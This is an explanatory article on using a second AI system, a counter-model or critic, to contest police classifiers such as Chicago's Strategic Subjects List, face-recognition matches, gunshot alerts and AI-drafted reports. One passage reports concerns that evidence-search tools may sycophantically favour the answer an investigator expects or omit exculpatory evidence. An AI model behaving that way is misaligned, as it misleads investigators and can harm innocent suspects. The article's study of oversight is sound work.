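# Using one AI system to contest another's decisions: the proposal for a counter-model to check police classifiers

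## The idea of one AI system contesting another

A contesting algorithm is an AI system that checks another AI system's decisions and challenges those that look wrong. The legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren (2020), in *Contesting algorithms*, proposed using one to check the automated filters that remove posts and videos from online platforms. The same design could check software that identifies people, places or signals for police officers to act on.

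A case from Chicago shows where such a check would fit. In 2013 the city's police sent a commander to the home of Robert McDaniel, then 22, whom an algorithm had marked as a potential risk or perpetrator of gun violence. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the algorithm helped to assemble a "heat list" by looking for patterns that might predict future offenders or victims. A second AI system examining McDaniel's entry before the visit might have reported that his place on the list rested on how often he had met the police, and on little that he had done. That objection would have had some basis. Just Tech's *Impact assessment of human algorithm feedback loops* describes the list, formally called the Strategic Subjects List, as a deliberate device for directing police toward people who already had more contact with public services and the police. A human reviewer could then have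 weighed the objection against the score before deciding whether to send anyone to McDaniel's home.

### The parts of the arrangement

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A police classifier sorts people, places or signals into those that police should act on and those they should leave alone. Most classifiers compute a score, s(x), for how strongly a case x resembles past examples of a category, then compare it with a threshold, t, that the operator chooses. When s(x) reaches t, a police classifier flags the case.

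A false positive is a flag on a case that does not belong in the category, such as a person who would never have fired a gun. A false negative is a case that belongs in the category but is not flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In a hypothetical city, a classifier scores 10,000 residents, 100 of whom will take part in a shooting within the year. At one threshold it flags 70 of those 100, along with 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 people. About seven in eight of its 565 flags are therefore false positives. If the police raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged only 1% of the uninvolved residents, or 99 people, it might flag only 40 of the 100 and miss the other 60.

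A counter-model is a separate statistical model that scores the same cases as the decision system (the AI system under challenge). It dissents when the decision system's score s(x) is at or above the threshold t but the counter-model's score c(x) is below its own threshold u. A dissent is an output that marks a decision as wrong or unsupported. A critic also produces dissents, but it gives reasons for them, in words or as a structured argument. For example, it might point out that two arrests in a person's record ended without a charge. The adjudicator is the person or body that sees both the decision and the dissent and then decides.

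Suppose that in the invented city the counter-model dissents from 300 of the 495 false positives and, mistakenly, from 10 of the 70 correct flags. If the adjudicator accepted every dissent, 255 flags would remain, 195 of them false. The number of people whom police approach without cause would fall by about three-fifths, but the number of missed cases would rise by ten. The counter-model would not identify the 30 people whom the classifier originally missed, because it reviews only flags.

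A decision process is contestable if people can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Contestability differs from what computer scientists call recourse, a person's ability to change a model's output by changing something about their own situation. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Conceptualising Contestability* that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the decision was correct. Advice to McDaniel on how to get off the list would be recourse, while contesting the entry would mean arguing that he should never have been on it.

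Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, set out what contesting an AI system requires. The contested system needs a model, a method for explaining its outputs and a method of redress, which revises its decisions when a challenge succeeds. The challenger, whether a human or another AI system, needs a way to generate grounds for the challenge, and the two sides need a way to interact. Leofante and colleagues distinguish challenges to a single output, to the reasoning behind that output, and to the model as a whole. In their example, a set of rules refuses a loan to an applicant with career breaks. She can dispute the refusal, the step that treated her breaks as a lack of continuous employment, or the general rule that ties loans to continuous employment.

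In the Chicago case, the corresponding challenges would be that McDaniel did not belong on the list, that the software should not have treated his police contacts as a sign of danger, and that lists designed this way generally identify the wrong people. A challenger can dispute an output without an explanation of it, but Leofante and colleagues argue that challenging the reasoning or the whole model requires one. If a vendor keeps a commercial product's workings secret, a counter-model with the case data can still produce a rival score, but it cannot challenge the product's reasoning.

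### Neither an attack nor an audit

In machine learning, the word "adversarial" often refers to attacks. An attacker alters an input so that a model misreads it, for example by wearing a printed pattern that stops a camera system from detecting a person. Obfuscation, which Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum have defended as a form of protest, adds noise to personal data so that its collectors can infer less from it. Both tactics degrade what the model receives. A counter-model scores the same case without altering the input and openly reports any disagreement to someone who can act on it.

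In this literature, the word "adversarial" also comes from legal procedure, in which opposing parties put their positions to a judge or jury. Elkin-Koren developed her proposal further with Maayan Perel, also a legal scholar, and *Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023) bases their model on that procedure. The paper also mentions generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning technique, as a precedent, but the comparison is loose. In such a network, one model produces synthetic data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The purpose is better training, neither model represents a neglected interest, and there is no judge.

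An audit examines a whole system, usually once or at intervals. An auditor might take a year of flags, compute the share of false positives in each district and recommend a new threshold. That can improve next year's decisions, but it doesn't help someone the classifier flags tonight. A contesting algorithm runs on every decision of the relevant kind before the decision takes effect. Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that individual appeals and collective audits protect due process, but they consider both insufficient. They make a similar complaint about platforms' transparency reports, which give aggregate figures and omit the removed content, so a reader cannot work out what rule the filter applies. A contesting algorithm would record the particular decisions on which the two systems differed, and an auditor could also use that record.

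### Elkin-Koren's design for content filters

The proposal responds to a fault in how platforms set up their filters. A filter is often designed to optimise a single goal, such as blocking hate speech or removing material that infringes copyright, and it leaves out other public values. Elkin-Koren's examples of these values are free speech and fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, for instance in teaching or criticism. She had presented the idea at Harvard Law School in October 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the talk, *Contesting Algorithms*, specifies that the copyright filter removes what rightholders define as infringing.

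If a teacher uploads a lecture containing twenty seconds of a feature film, a filter that looks for matches with the studio's samples will find one and give it a high score. The filter is correct by its own standard, because its objective doesn't account for educational use. Better matching would only increase its confidence that the lecture should be removed. Elkin-Koren therefore proposes deliberately introducing friction through a second, public AI system that represents the values the first leaves out, rather than making the filter more accurate.

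Elkin-Koren and Perel restate the procedure in detail, citing the 2020 article. When the platform's filter marks content for removal, the second system, which they call a "Public AI Content Moderation System", checks the content before the removal takes effect. This system would be designed to reflect a declared set of societal values. Its norms would come from independent bodies, such as civil society organisations or the judiciary, and would change as those bodies' views changed. If the public system also selects the content for removal, the platform removes it. Otherwise, the removal waits until the conflict is resolved.

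The conflict can go to human review, or a program can settle it from the scores that the two systems produced. The article gives no formula for the second option, and anyone building the system would need one. Suppose that the filter gives the teacher's lecture 0.95 for infringement and the public system gives it 0.80 for lawful educational use. These scores measure different things, so the conflict can't be settled by choosing the larger one or averaging them. Somebody has to decide how much educational value outweighs how much infringement, which is the value judgement the procedure was meant to bring into the open. Human review doesn't need a formula, but the article doesn't say who would employ the reviewer.

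Once the dispute is resolved, both systems are updated with the result. A ruling that the lecture may stay up would give the platform's filter information about classrooms that its original objective left out, and would give the public system a record that its challenge succeeded. This update distinguishes the design from an ordinary appeal, in which a user may win back a post while the filter goes on removing others like it. Two systems that learn from the same rulings may also come to agree more often, and the second would no longer be a check on the first if it always agreed. The proposal does not address this side effect.

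The design has the same limitation as the counter-model in the invented city. The public system receives only content that the filter has selected for removal, so the procedure can correct excessive removal but cannot detect harmful material that the filter let through. This limitation follows from the design's purpose of protecting lawful speech from a powerful filter.

### The version with Perel

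In the 2023 article, the two authors present the procedure as part of a wider argument about democracy. They observe that courts leave room for disagreement over what a rule means. Different judges may weigh the same values differently, the public can read and criticise their reasons, and legislators can change the law. A filter applies one trade-off to every case at a given moment, and nobody outside the platform can inspect it.

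Elkin-Koren and Perel give the example of Manny Marotta, a history graduate whose accounts, called 100 Years Ago Live, reported the events of a century earlier as current news. On 29 July 2021 he posted that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the National Socialist German Workers' Party, with a black-and-white photograph. Instagram automatically removed the post for breaching its community guidelines, then rejected Marotta's appeal, saying the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations". Elkin-Koren and Perel think Hitler's name or image most probably triggered the filter by mistake. Their main objection, which applies even if the removal was right, is that the process left no room to weigh the danger of spreading extremist material against the value of teaching history.

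Under the contesting design, the filter's decision would have gone to a public system before the post was removed. A system that gave weight to historical education might have dissented, in which case the post would have stayed up until a reviewer or a scoring rule settled the disagreement. A system that civil society groups had designed to suppress Nazi imagery might have agreed with Instagram. The paper uses Marotta's case to show what is missing and does not run it through a working system. It acknowledges that the outcome depends on whose norms are built into the public system, and suggests that several such systems could run side by side, each with different trade-offs.

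The design follows three principles. The contesting system is a separate layer that does not try to rebuild the platform's own filter, it changes as norms change, and it is meant to expose controversy without imposing any particular trade-off. The third principle has a legal motive as well as a democratic one. A law telling platforms which speech to keep might count as an unconstitutional interference with free expression, but the authors hope that a law requiring only a checking procedure would not. They expect the procedure to produce information about individual removals on a large scale, reveal the choices hidden in the filter, and put continuing pressure on a system that otherwise learns only from the platform's own goals. They also argue that such a check makes the deciding body more accountable, but they do not test this.

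The authors also propose a second design, the separation of functions, which they name after the separation of powers. Platforms today use the same software, labels and user data to target advertising, recommend content and enforce rules on speech. Under the separation of functions, an external, independent system would take over the legally required work of finding and removing unlawful content, and the platform would keep its own system for its commercial rules. Neither system would review the other's decision on a post, because each has a different task. This design affects only removals that follow from a legal duty, whereas the contesting design can intervene in any removal.

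The article calls the legally required part of this work "law enforcement functions", by which it means platforms' removal of illegal content, not the work of police forces. Elkin-Koren and Perel propose both designs as ways platforms could reconfigure their systems, but report no prototype or trial.

### Who else has proposed it, and who has proposed it for police

The idea of automatic review is slightly older than Elkin-Koren's article. In 2019, Marco Almada, writing about automated decisions in general, suggested that a trusted third party's algorithm could review a decision. Lyons and colleagues note that this could protect a company's trade secrets, because the reviewing algorithm need not open the black box. Mireille Hildebrandt made a broader demand the same year, which she called "agonistic machine learning". She wants companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning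 to explore and enable other ways of modelling the same person or event, so that those who bear the consequences can make their view count. General design guidance for contestable AI has since come to include a second automated system outside the deciding organisation, but this guidance is still limited. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), which builds on a framework of five system features and six development practices, acknowledges that the framework has not been validated and gives practitioners too few examples to apply it directly.

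Most work on contestability has assumed that the challenger is human. In every approach that Leofante and colleagues identified in their 2024 review of the field, the challengers were people, whether the person affected, a representative, a group, a professional or a regulator. They searched an index of computer science publications for the words "contestable" and "contestability", so they could easily have missed an article called *Contesting algorithms* in a journal of social research. Their general finding still fits a case in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a collection of disputes over AI systems, which lists affected individuals and public-interest groups as the challengers to the New York police's use of the face-matching service Clearview AI to identify protesters.

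Responses to a 2019 Australian consultation suggest that people seldom thought of using AI to contest an AI system's decisions. In April and May that year, the Australian government invited comments on a draft AI ethics framework. One of its eight principles, contestability, was that people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. The government received more than 130 written submissions from companies, universities, public bodies, community organisations and individuals. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 that the government published and analysed the 65 that used words such as "contest", "appeal", "recourse" or "redress". Only a couple considered how someone might contest a decision inside the AI system itself or with another AI system.

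The relevant submissions that Lyons and colleagues describe lean toward the first of those possibilities. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, considered building due process into AI systems. Submissions from the health sector discussed how clinicians could challenge an output within the system they were using. Neither idea involves a second AI system contesting the first. Most submissions called for the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court, and some insisted on a human reviewer.

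Lyons and colleagues suggest that the existing procedures may simply be the best ones, or that people may prefer what they know or fail to imagine alternatives. The sample does not represent the Australian public, since academic and private-sector bodies wrote most of the submissions, and a submission that doesn't mention a second AI system doesn't necessarily oppose one. A counter-model whose disagreements go to a human adjudicator would even satisfy the submission that claimed a right to "a final determination made by a person".

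None of these authors applies the design to the police. Elkin-Koren and Perel write about online speech, and Leofante and colleagues use a loan as their example. Hildebrandt comes closest because her demand covers governments, but she asks for alternative models in general and does not describe a check on police flags. The policing version therefore seems to have no founding paper and is a sketch by analogy with the content filter. Nobody appears to have published a specification of the inputs, objective, thresholds and adjudicator for a police counter-model, and no police force appears to run one.

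### What changes when the decision belongs to the police

A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, though perhaps too late for a news item to find its audience, but police cannot undo a mistaken stop or arrest. A court may exclude the evidence or award compensation, but the person has still spent an hour being questioned in the street or a night in a cell. A counter-model's dissent can help correct the record afterwards, but it can prevent the harm only if it comes before officers act.

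The rule that disagreement postpones action therefore protects more in policing than it does online, but it can also do more harm. Police can take days to review a list of people they plan to visit, and little is lost if a visit happens two days later. An alert from a gunshot sensor leaves only minutes for review. If every disagreement held back the patrol car until a human had reviewed it, the counter-model would delay help to people who had been shot. If the counter-model could never hold back the car, it would only record its disagreement.

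The dispute is also of a different kind. Everyone could see Marotta's post, and the disagreement was over which values should govern it. A police flag is a claim of fact, for instance that a person is likely to be involved in a shooting or that a sound was a gunshot. A public system for speech can succeed by showing that reasonable people differ, but a counter-model for police has to be right about the facts often enough to deserve an adjudicator's attention. Setting the threshold still involves values, because it determines how many uninvolved people the police may approach for each person they correctly identify.

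Using rulings as training data becomes harder for the same reason. A reviewer could judge Marotta's post by reading it, but a reviewer of McDaniel's entry could check only whether the records were accurate and supported the score, not what he was going to do. If the police visit him and no shooting follows, the flag may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented one. A ruling in such a case is an opinion about the evidence at the time, and a system that treats it as a confirmed outcome will learn the reviewer's habits along with the facts.

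In one respect, the case for a counter-model is stronger in policing than in Marotta's dispute with Instagram, because a person on a police list may not know that the list exists. Marotta knew that Instagram had removed his post and could appeal, even though he lost. Lyons and colleagues report that, according to submissions they reviewed, people must know about a decision before they can challenge it, and that some submissions raised concerns about leaving the burden of contesting to the people harmed. They cite Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts automatically. A tribunal overturned debts for individuals who sought review, but the government kept the system running until a class action forced it to concede that the scheme was unlawful. Many people never challenged their notices. A counter-model that examines every flag does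 not depend on the person concerned finding out, hiring a lawyer and complaining.

A counter-model may have trouble finding a single police decision to examine, because an officer decides whether to act on a classifier's flag and may have other grounds for a stop. When a content filter removes a post, the output and the action are practically the same event. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a National Academies workshop record, describes one speaker's expectation that courts would consider predictive analyses as part of the "totality of the evidence", alongside informants, tips and observation. Another contributor, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, described a future in which a private company's platform combines predictions with video analytics, licence plate readers, gunshot detection and social media analysis. In such a setting, a counter-model could successfully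 contest the flag, but an informant's tip could still justify the stop.

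## Choosing the police decision to contest and obtaining the evidence

Anyone building a counter-model for the police must first choose which kind of decision it will contest. Officers act on some classifier outputs within minutes and on others after weeks, so the time available to contest an output depends on this choice. The builder also needs known outcomes to measure how often the counter-model's objections are correct, and often nobody learns whether the classifier was right.

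### Outputs that police act on

A place forecast marks the areas where a model predicts crime in a coming period. Commanders use forecasts to plan patrols, so a counter-model might have hours or days to respond. Data on where crime actually occurred is harder to obtain, because police know only of crimes that people report or officers notice. Officers notice more crime where they patrol more, which is one source of label bias. A counter-model could therefore dissent on the grounds that a forecast follows past policing more closely than it follows crime.

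Researchers at the University of Chicago produced evidence of this sort in 2022. Their model uses the city's public logs of violent and property crime to predict where and when more will occur. They modelled arrests separately and found that in wealthier areas arrests rose when crime rose, while in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people from Chicago-area community organisations, research and the public sector about such bias. Some wanted to use the evidence to allocate patrols more fairly, and others wanted to use it to reject predictive policing altogether. Even if a counter-model is right to dispute a forecast of where crime will occur, that doesn't settle what the police should do instead.

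No police department had deployed the Chicago model when Ziosi and Pruss wrote. *Time* named the predictive policing programme in Santa Cruz, California, one of the best inventions of 2011, but in 2020 the city became the first in America to ban the practice. Prediction is still used in broader products, however. According to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026), police in South Fulton, near Atlanta, have partnered with IBM on a platform that combines data and helps to predict crime patterns.

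A person's risk score gives a counter-model more to check. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which ran from 2012 to 2019, covered everyone the city's police had arrested in a four-year period. It scored each person from 1 to 500 on their risk of committing or suffering gun violence in the next eighteen months. Its inputs included age at the latest arrest, drug arrests and whether the person had been a shooting victim. As Joh recounts in *Police Technology Experiments* (2025), the city's inspector general found that the police did not update the scores regularly and that an arrest counted even if it ended in an acquittal or without charges. A counter-model could have recalculated a score from current records, and a critic could have pointed to any acquittal the score ignored.

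The consequences of a high score were less clear, because district commanders chose their own response. Joh reports that in 2016 police arrested 280 people with scores, while 26 attended a meeting about social services. An adjudicator can't judge how much a mistake would matter without knowing whether a flag will bring an offer of help or closer surveillance. The builder should therefore tie the check to a definite action, such as a home visit. Los Angeles ran its own programme for identifying high-risk people, Operation LASER, which also ended in 2019.

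In a face recognition search, an officer runs a photograph of an unknown person, sometimes after editing it, against a database of known faces. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and the officer compares them by eye. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), a public defender describes the usual next step, in which a detective shows a witness an array of six pictures that includes the chosen candidate's. If the witness picks that picture, the police make an arrest.

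A second matching program could search with the unedited photograph and report whether it ranks someone else first or finds no close match. It should do so before the witness sees the array, because the software has selected a face for its resemblance to the culprit and the witness may pick an innocent lookalike. The defender said that courts then mainly examine whether the array itself was fair. An alibi or a trial may later reveal a false match, but a guilty plea can close the case without establishing whether the match was correct. By 2016, at least a quarter of the roughly 15,000 state and local police agencies in the United States had access to face recognition. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* lists face recognition and number plate recognition among the police uses of AI that the government considers most promising.

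Gunshot alerts leave the least time to contest a decision. In the ShotSpotter system, microphones pick up a sound, an algorithm classifies it, and the company's analysts listen to the recording before they alert the police. Chicago police responded to 50,176 such alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. According to the inspector general's figures in Joh's article, officers found evidence of a gun offence in 9.1% of responses and made a related investigatory stop in 2.1%. A shooter can leave before the police arrive, so the remaining alerts weren't necessarily false. For most alerts, nobody finds out what the sound was. A counter-model could score the same recording in seconds, but its builder would have few confirmed cases to show that it was more accurate.

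The alerts also influenced officers who were not responding to a particular alert. In 13.9% of the stop reports the inspector general sampled, officers cited the general pattern of alerts as a reason for a stop or for their conduct during it. A dissent that reached the dispatcher but left the original alert in the records would not reduce this influence. Ziosi and Pruss report that city officials later announced they would end the ShotSpotter contract by September 2024.

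A licence plate reader is easier to check, because an officer can compare the reading with the plate. But misread plates have led officers to pursue and arrest the wrong people, according to *Police Disclosure of AI*, a summary of a model law by the Policing Project, an American organisation that drafts rules for police technology.

### Tools that search evidence and draft reports

Many of the tools that police adopted in 2025 and 2026 use language models and produce text. Because these tools provide no score or threshold for a counter-model to compare with its own, the natural way to challenge them is with a critic.

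Investigators load phone extractions, camera footage, payment records and jail calls into an evidence-search tool and ask it questions. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* describes a demonstration of one such tool, TimePilot, using the Boston Marathon bombing case. A user asks which leads about a suspect's travel to Russia need following up, and the software lists steps investigators should have taken and reasons the travel matters. At least a dozen agencies were using TimePilot, and a rival company, Truleo, claimed hundreds of police departments as customers. Axios reported that 12 agencies were testing a third tool, Longeye, in January 2026, while The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 are in the early stages of adopting it.

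Critics worry that these tools will favour the answer an investigator already expects, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Laperruque (2026) explains in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* that people rate agreeable answers more highly and return to the systems that give them, so training on their ratings and habits makes the systems even more agreeable. A case-summary tool trained this way might favour evidence against the current suspect. Laperruque has no measurements from police products, so this is a plausible risk that still needs testing.

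A tool can also mislead an investigator by answering only the question asked, even if it doesn't flatter them. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers gave The Record the example of an investigator who asks for every mention of a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car, when the evidence that clears the suspect may involve none of them. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who has evaluated Truleo's software, thinks outright invention is unlikely but omission is a major weakness. He also doubts that investigators will save as much time as promised, because a careful investigator still has to read the sources. Truleo and Allometric, another vendor, say that users are responsible for checking. One South Carolina sheriff said he always goes back to the original evidence.

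Truleo encourages police to ask its system what they are missing in a case, which comes close to asking for a critic. But a model that searches for gaps in its own summary may overlook the same document twice. A separate critic could search the file for evidence that someone else committed the crime and return the documents themselves. Officers could read them to check the critic's dissent, and an investigation that runs for weeks leaves time to do so.

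Report-drafting tools turn body-camera audio into a written account, which the officer then edits. San Francisco police are piloting one, Axon's Draft One, for citations and lower-level cases. The draft matters because, as Ferguson argues in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the police report is often the only official record of an incident and affects decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. A critic could compare the report with the recording and list the statements that the recording doesn't support. But according to the digital rights group EFF, Draft One doesn't save its first draft, so the critic couldn't establish whether the software or the officer introduced an unsupported statement. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) warned district attorneys that nobody had independently evaluated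 such products, and Laperruque was still making that complaint about Draft One in August 2026.

### When to run the check

In a check before deployment, the counter-model scores past cases, and the builder looks for groups of cases on which it and the police tool disagree. At that stage the police can still change the tool's threshold or decline to buy it. Under the Policing Project's framework for AI legislation, an agency would have to show that a tool is fit for its purpose before it is approved. Local conditions matter in such a test. One defender told Jin and Salehi of having seen no study of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic noise might affect it. The result can also go out of date. Researchers who reviewed the 2013 pilot of Chicago's list concluded that it did not appear to have reduced gun violence, and the next four versions had no such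 evaluation.

If a counter-model disagrees with a classifier's flag before police act on it, the disagreement can still spare someone a stop or an arrest. The Policing Project suggests a human version of this check, in which a second forensic examiner independently repeats a face comparison before police act on it. Checking at this point works well for face matches, person lists and evidence summaries, because police can usually wait a day before acting on them. It works poorly for gunshot alerts because it would delay the response.

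A check after the action can draw on whatever the officers found. It can support a complaint or a criminal defence, and across many cases it can show that a tool isn't working. The same framework would have agencies watch for anomalies, such as a sudden change in the number of gunshots a system detects, and stop using a tool once its benefits no longer justify its costs.

For a first attempt, the face match before the photo array is probably the best decision to contest. It leads to a definite action, there is time to review it, and a second program can work from the same photograph. A list of planned home visits is nearly as good a choice, provided that the counter-model checks the records behind each score and isn't treated as able to predict who will be shot.

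### What the builder needs

The builder then needs access to five things. Few builders will get all five, but they can often do a narrower check with the ones they get.

| Needed | Purpose | What the builder can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs for the case | Scoring the same case as the police tool | Check single facts against court files or the person's own papers |
| The output and the threshold | Finding disagreements and seeing how close the decision was | Work from the flag alone, which shows only that s(x) reached t |
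| Training data | Finding errors and gaps in what the tool learned | Train on public crime records or on a sample of past cases |
| The right to query the tool | Changing one input and observing the new output | Compare past cases that are alike in most respects, a weaker test |
| Outcome records | Measuring which system is right more often | Ask reviewers to judge a sample, which measures agreement with them and not the truth |

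The Chicago forecast shows that public data can sometimes replace a vendor's data. Its developers trained it on open records and analysed similar logs from seven other cities. Face recognition has no such public substitute, because the counter-model's builder needs the police database to search the same faces.

Permission to see records doesn't help if nobody kept them. A defender told Jin and Salehi that officers in one jurisdiction were required to save only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results from a face search. A later reviewer couldn't tell from the screenshot whether the ninth candidate had scored almost as high. Another participant asked a software company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. A police force that wants a counter-model should therefore start by logging the photograph before and after editing, the full list of candidates with their scores,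 the threshold and the software version.

### What public defenders run into

Jin and Salehi offer the closest look at how people try to obtain such evidence. Between December 2022 and August 2023 they interviewed 17 members of the American public defence community. Thirteen were public defenders, and the rest were technologists, a scientist and a technology law expert. They recruited through a professional mailing list and personal introductions, and most interviews lasted about an hour. They asked about software that the government uses to convict and imprison people, mainly face recognition and DNA analysis. The study can't show how common each obstacle is, and it omits the views of police, prosecutors, judges and vendors.

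The first obstacle was not knowing that the police had used a tool. Several participants believed that police deliberately concealed their use of face recognition. The file would mention that a witness had picked the client out of a photo array but omit the search that had put the client's picture there. Even when the police acknowledged the search, they could call it an investigative lead. Defendants can demand a hearing on the reliability of evidence that the prosecution will present at trial, but a lead isn't trial evidence. One defender said that most courts had refused to extend such hearings to leads.

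When defenders asked how a product worked, companies and government users refused to hand over source code, working copies of the software and even descriptions of its method, saying these were trade secrets. When a company did open its product to an expert, it could require a non-disclosure agreement first. The technology law expert described one company's agreement which, read strictly, would have stopped an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's consent. Under the same terms, the builder of a counter-model might be barred from telling the adjudicator that its result differed from the police classifier's. The builder should settle that point in the contract before anything else.

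Asking for help could also reveal the defence's strategy. When defence lawyers asked forensic laboratories to rerun DNA software with different assumptions, some laboratories told the prosecutor or asked the prosecutor's permission. A police force that hosts a counter-model could learn a lawyer's strategy from the queries, so an outside body should keep the query logs.

Some defenders were close to making a serious challenge when the prosecution or the company withdrew the software evidence, or the prosecutor offered a plea deal too good to refuse. The client benefited, but nobody tested the software, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. Such withdrawals also distort outcome records, because the cases in which a tool looked weakest may never produce a ruling about it.

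Access didn't guarantee that judges and jurors would take a challenge seriously. Participants described them as inclined to trust machines and defer to the police. Defenders relied on experts to explain the flaws, but many qualified people worked for vendors or the government, and in one jurisdiction courts paid experts only at the end of a case. A counter-model might find a flaw sooner than an overworked expert, but someone independent would still have to explain it.

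### Disclosure rules

The Policing Project's model statute would address the first of these obstacles by requiring police to disclose in their reports that they had used AI, so that prosecutors could tell defendants. Police would also have to keep an inventory of the AI tools they use in criminal investigations, including those that generate leads, corroborate suspicion or write reports, and publish a policy on them.

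The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), a bill with the same elements, sets them out in detail. It covers tools including face recognition and other biometric identification, plate readers, gunshot detection, person-based prediction and evidence analysis. At least 90 days before using a new product, an agency would have to publish its name and vendor, its capabilities and limitations, the types of data it takes in and produces, its permitted uses and copies of internal validation summaries. The police report would name each tool and describe its role, including whether it produced a lead or helped to identify a suspect. After an arrest, police would have 20 days to disclose any further use. They would have to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final version, and the drafting program would have to record who used it, what they changed and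 what material went into it.

Under these rules, a defendant would learn that there was something to contest, and a critic could compare the original draft with the final report. The rules wouldn't supply the score, the threshold, the training data or a right to query the tool. They also wouldn't cover someone in Robert McDaniel's position, because the bill sends the police report to the individual only after an arrest or citation, not after a warning visit. Residents could sue over a missing inventory or policy, but only the attorney general could sue over a missing disclosure in a particular case.

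Utah enacted a narrower rule in March 2025 and California another that October, as Thompson notes in *Police AI and "Sycophancy"*. California's law requires a notice on reports that officers wrote with AI and requires agencies to keep the first draft, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

### How much information is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask what a person must know in order to contest an automated decision. In their view, the person needs information that can support a demand that the authority revoke the decision, which includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. The evidence has to be enough to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision, so the person has to show a serious possibility of error. A counter-model's dissent needs to meet the same standard if it sends a case to an adjudicator.

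Someone contesting a single decision needs a reason to think that the model is wrong about them in particular. In the invented city described earlier, seven in eight flags were false, so every flagged resident could point to a high chance of error. Huang and Grote would class that as an objection to using the model at all, which its developers and the authority have to answer.

Such reasons could come from a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the output would change if an input were different. For a police flag, it would give an altered case x′ whose score s(x′) falls below the threshold t. Huang and Grote find that this helps with some errors and hardly at all with others. If a job applicant learns that the model would have selected him had he been white, he has grounds for a complaint. But suppose a hospital's model marks a vegan as at risk of chronic fatigue because of his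 diet. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply. The explanation tells him that his diet caused the prediction, but he needs medical knowledge to see the mistake. And if a bank has recorded a borrower's debts wrongly, or a police list includes an out-of-date arrest, it would be better to show the person the record than to generate explanations until one happens to expose the error.

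Another difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the authority can choose which to reveal. It might tell an applicant that more experience would have got him an interview, but not mention that being of another race would have too. A full check takes many tests because it must cover combinations of forbidden features. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With n forbidden features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 3 for two features and 31 for five.

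Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the people affected test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing on the model. The limit protects privacy, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People could check for the most likely errors first or spread their queries over different kinds of error, and a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them choose. Someone on Chicago's list might have asked whether their score would stay above the threshold if an arrest that had ended in acquittal were removed. A counter-model could help by running thousands of variations itself and picking out the few worth testing on the police model, though this would work only to the extent that the two models behaved alike.

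Huang and Grote acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. Case workers are expensive, companies will object that queries expose business secrets, and people who learn how a model works can adjust their behaviour to get the result they want. Police would object most strongly to the last of these. Huang and Grote also set aside decisions in which a person has the final say, because the individual must then find out how that person used the output as well. This matters for policing, where a flag usually passes through an officer. A query could show that the unedited photograph puts a different face at the top of the list, but not why the officer chose the third name on it.

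## Building and testing a statistical counter-model

A counter-model for a list of planned home visits needs an outcome to predict, records to train on, an objective and a rule for when to contest a visit. Its builder settles these in roughly that order, then tests the model on cases not used in training. A mistake in choosing the outcome is the hardest to notice, because the test data usually contain the same mistake.

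### The target and the data

A police force may describe the people on its list as "likely to be involved in a shooting". Before training a model, the builder has to define that phrase as a recorded event within a fixed period, such as the eighteen months that Chicago's list used. An arrest, a charge, a conviction and a hospital admission for a gunshot wound would each pick out different people.

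This step can take a lot of work, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) shows. The paper studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. RisCanvi predicts whether a person will begin a new prison sentence within five years of release. But some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so a return doesn't always mean a new offence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a labelling program and gave samples of its output to researchers at the Catalan justice department. The researchers explained each error they found, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels matched the researchers'. They could then label more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training set.

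Singh and Castillo avoid rearrest as a prediction target, although it would have been easier to use, because an arrest has not been tested in court and because police often arrest some groups at higher rates than others. Other tools do use rearrest, including COMPAS, an American risk score. Researchers have disputed its fairness since 2016.

Where possible, the builder should take outcomes from records that police did not create. Hospitals record gunshot wounds whether or not police solve the shooting, and courts record acquittals. Residents report burglaries and stolen cars, although the police usually hold those reports. Surveys can estimate how many people in an area use drugs, but not whether a particular person does.

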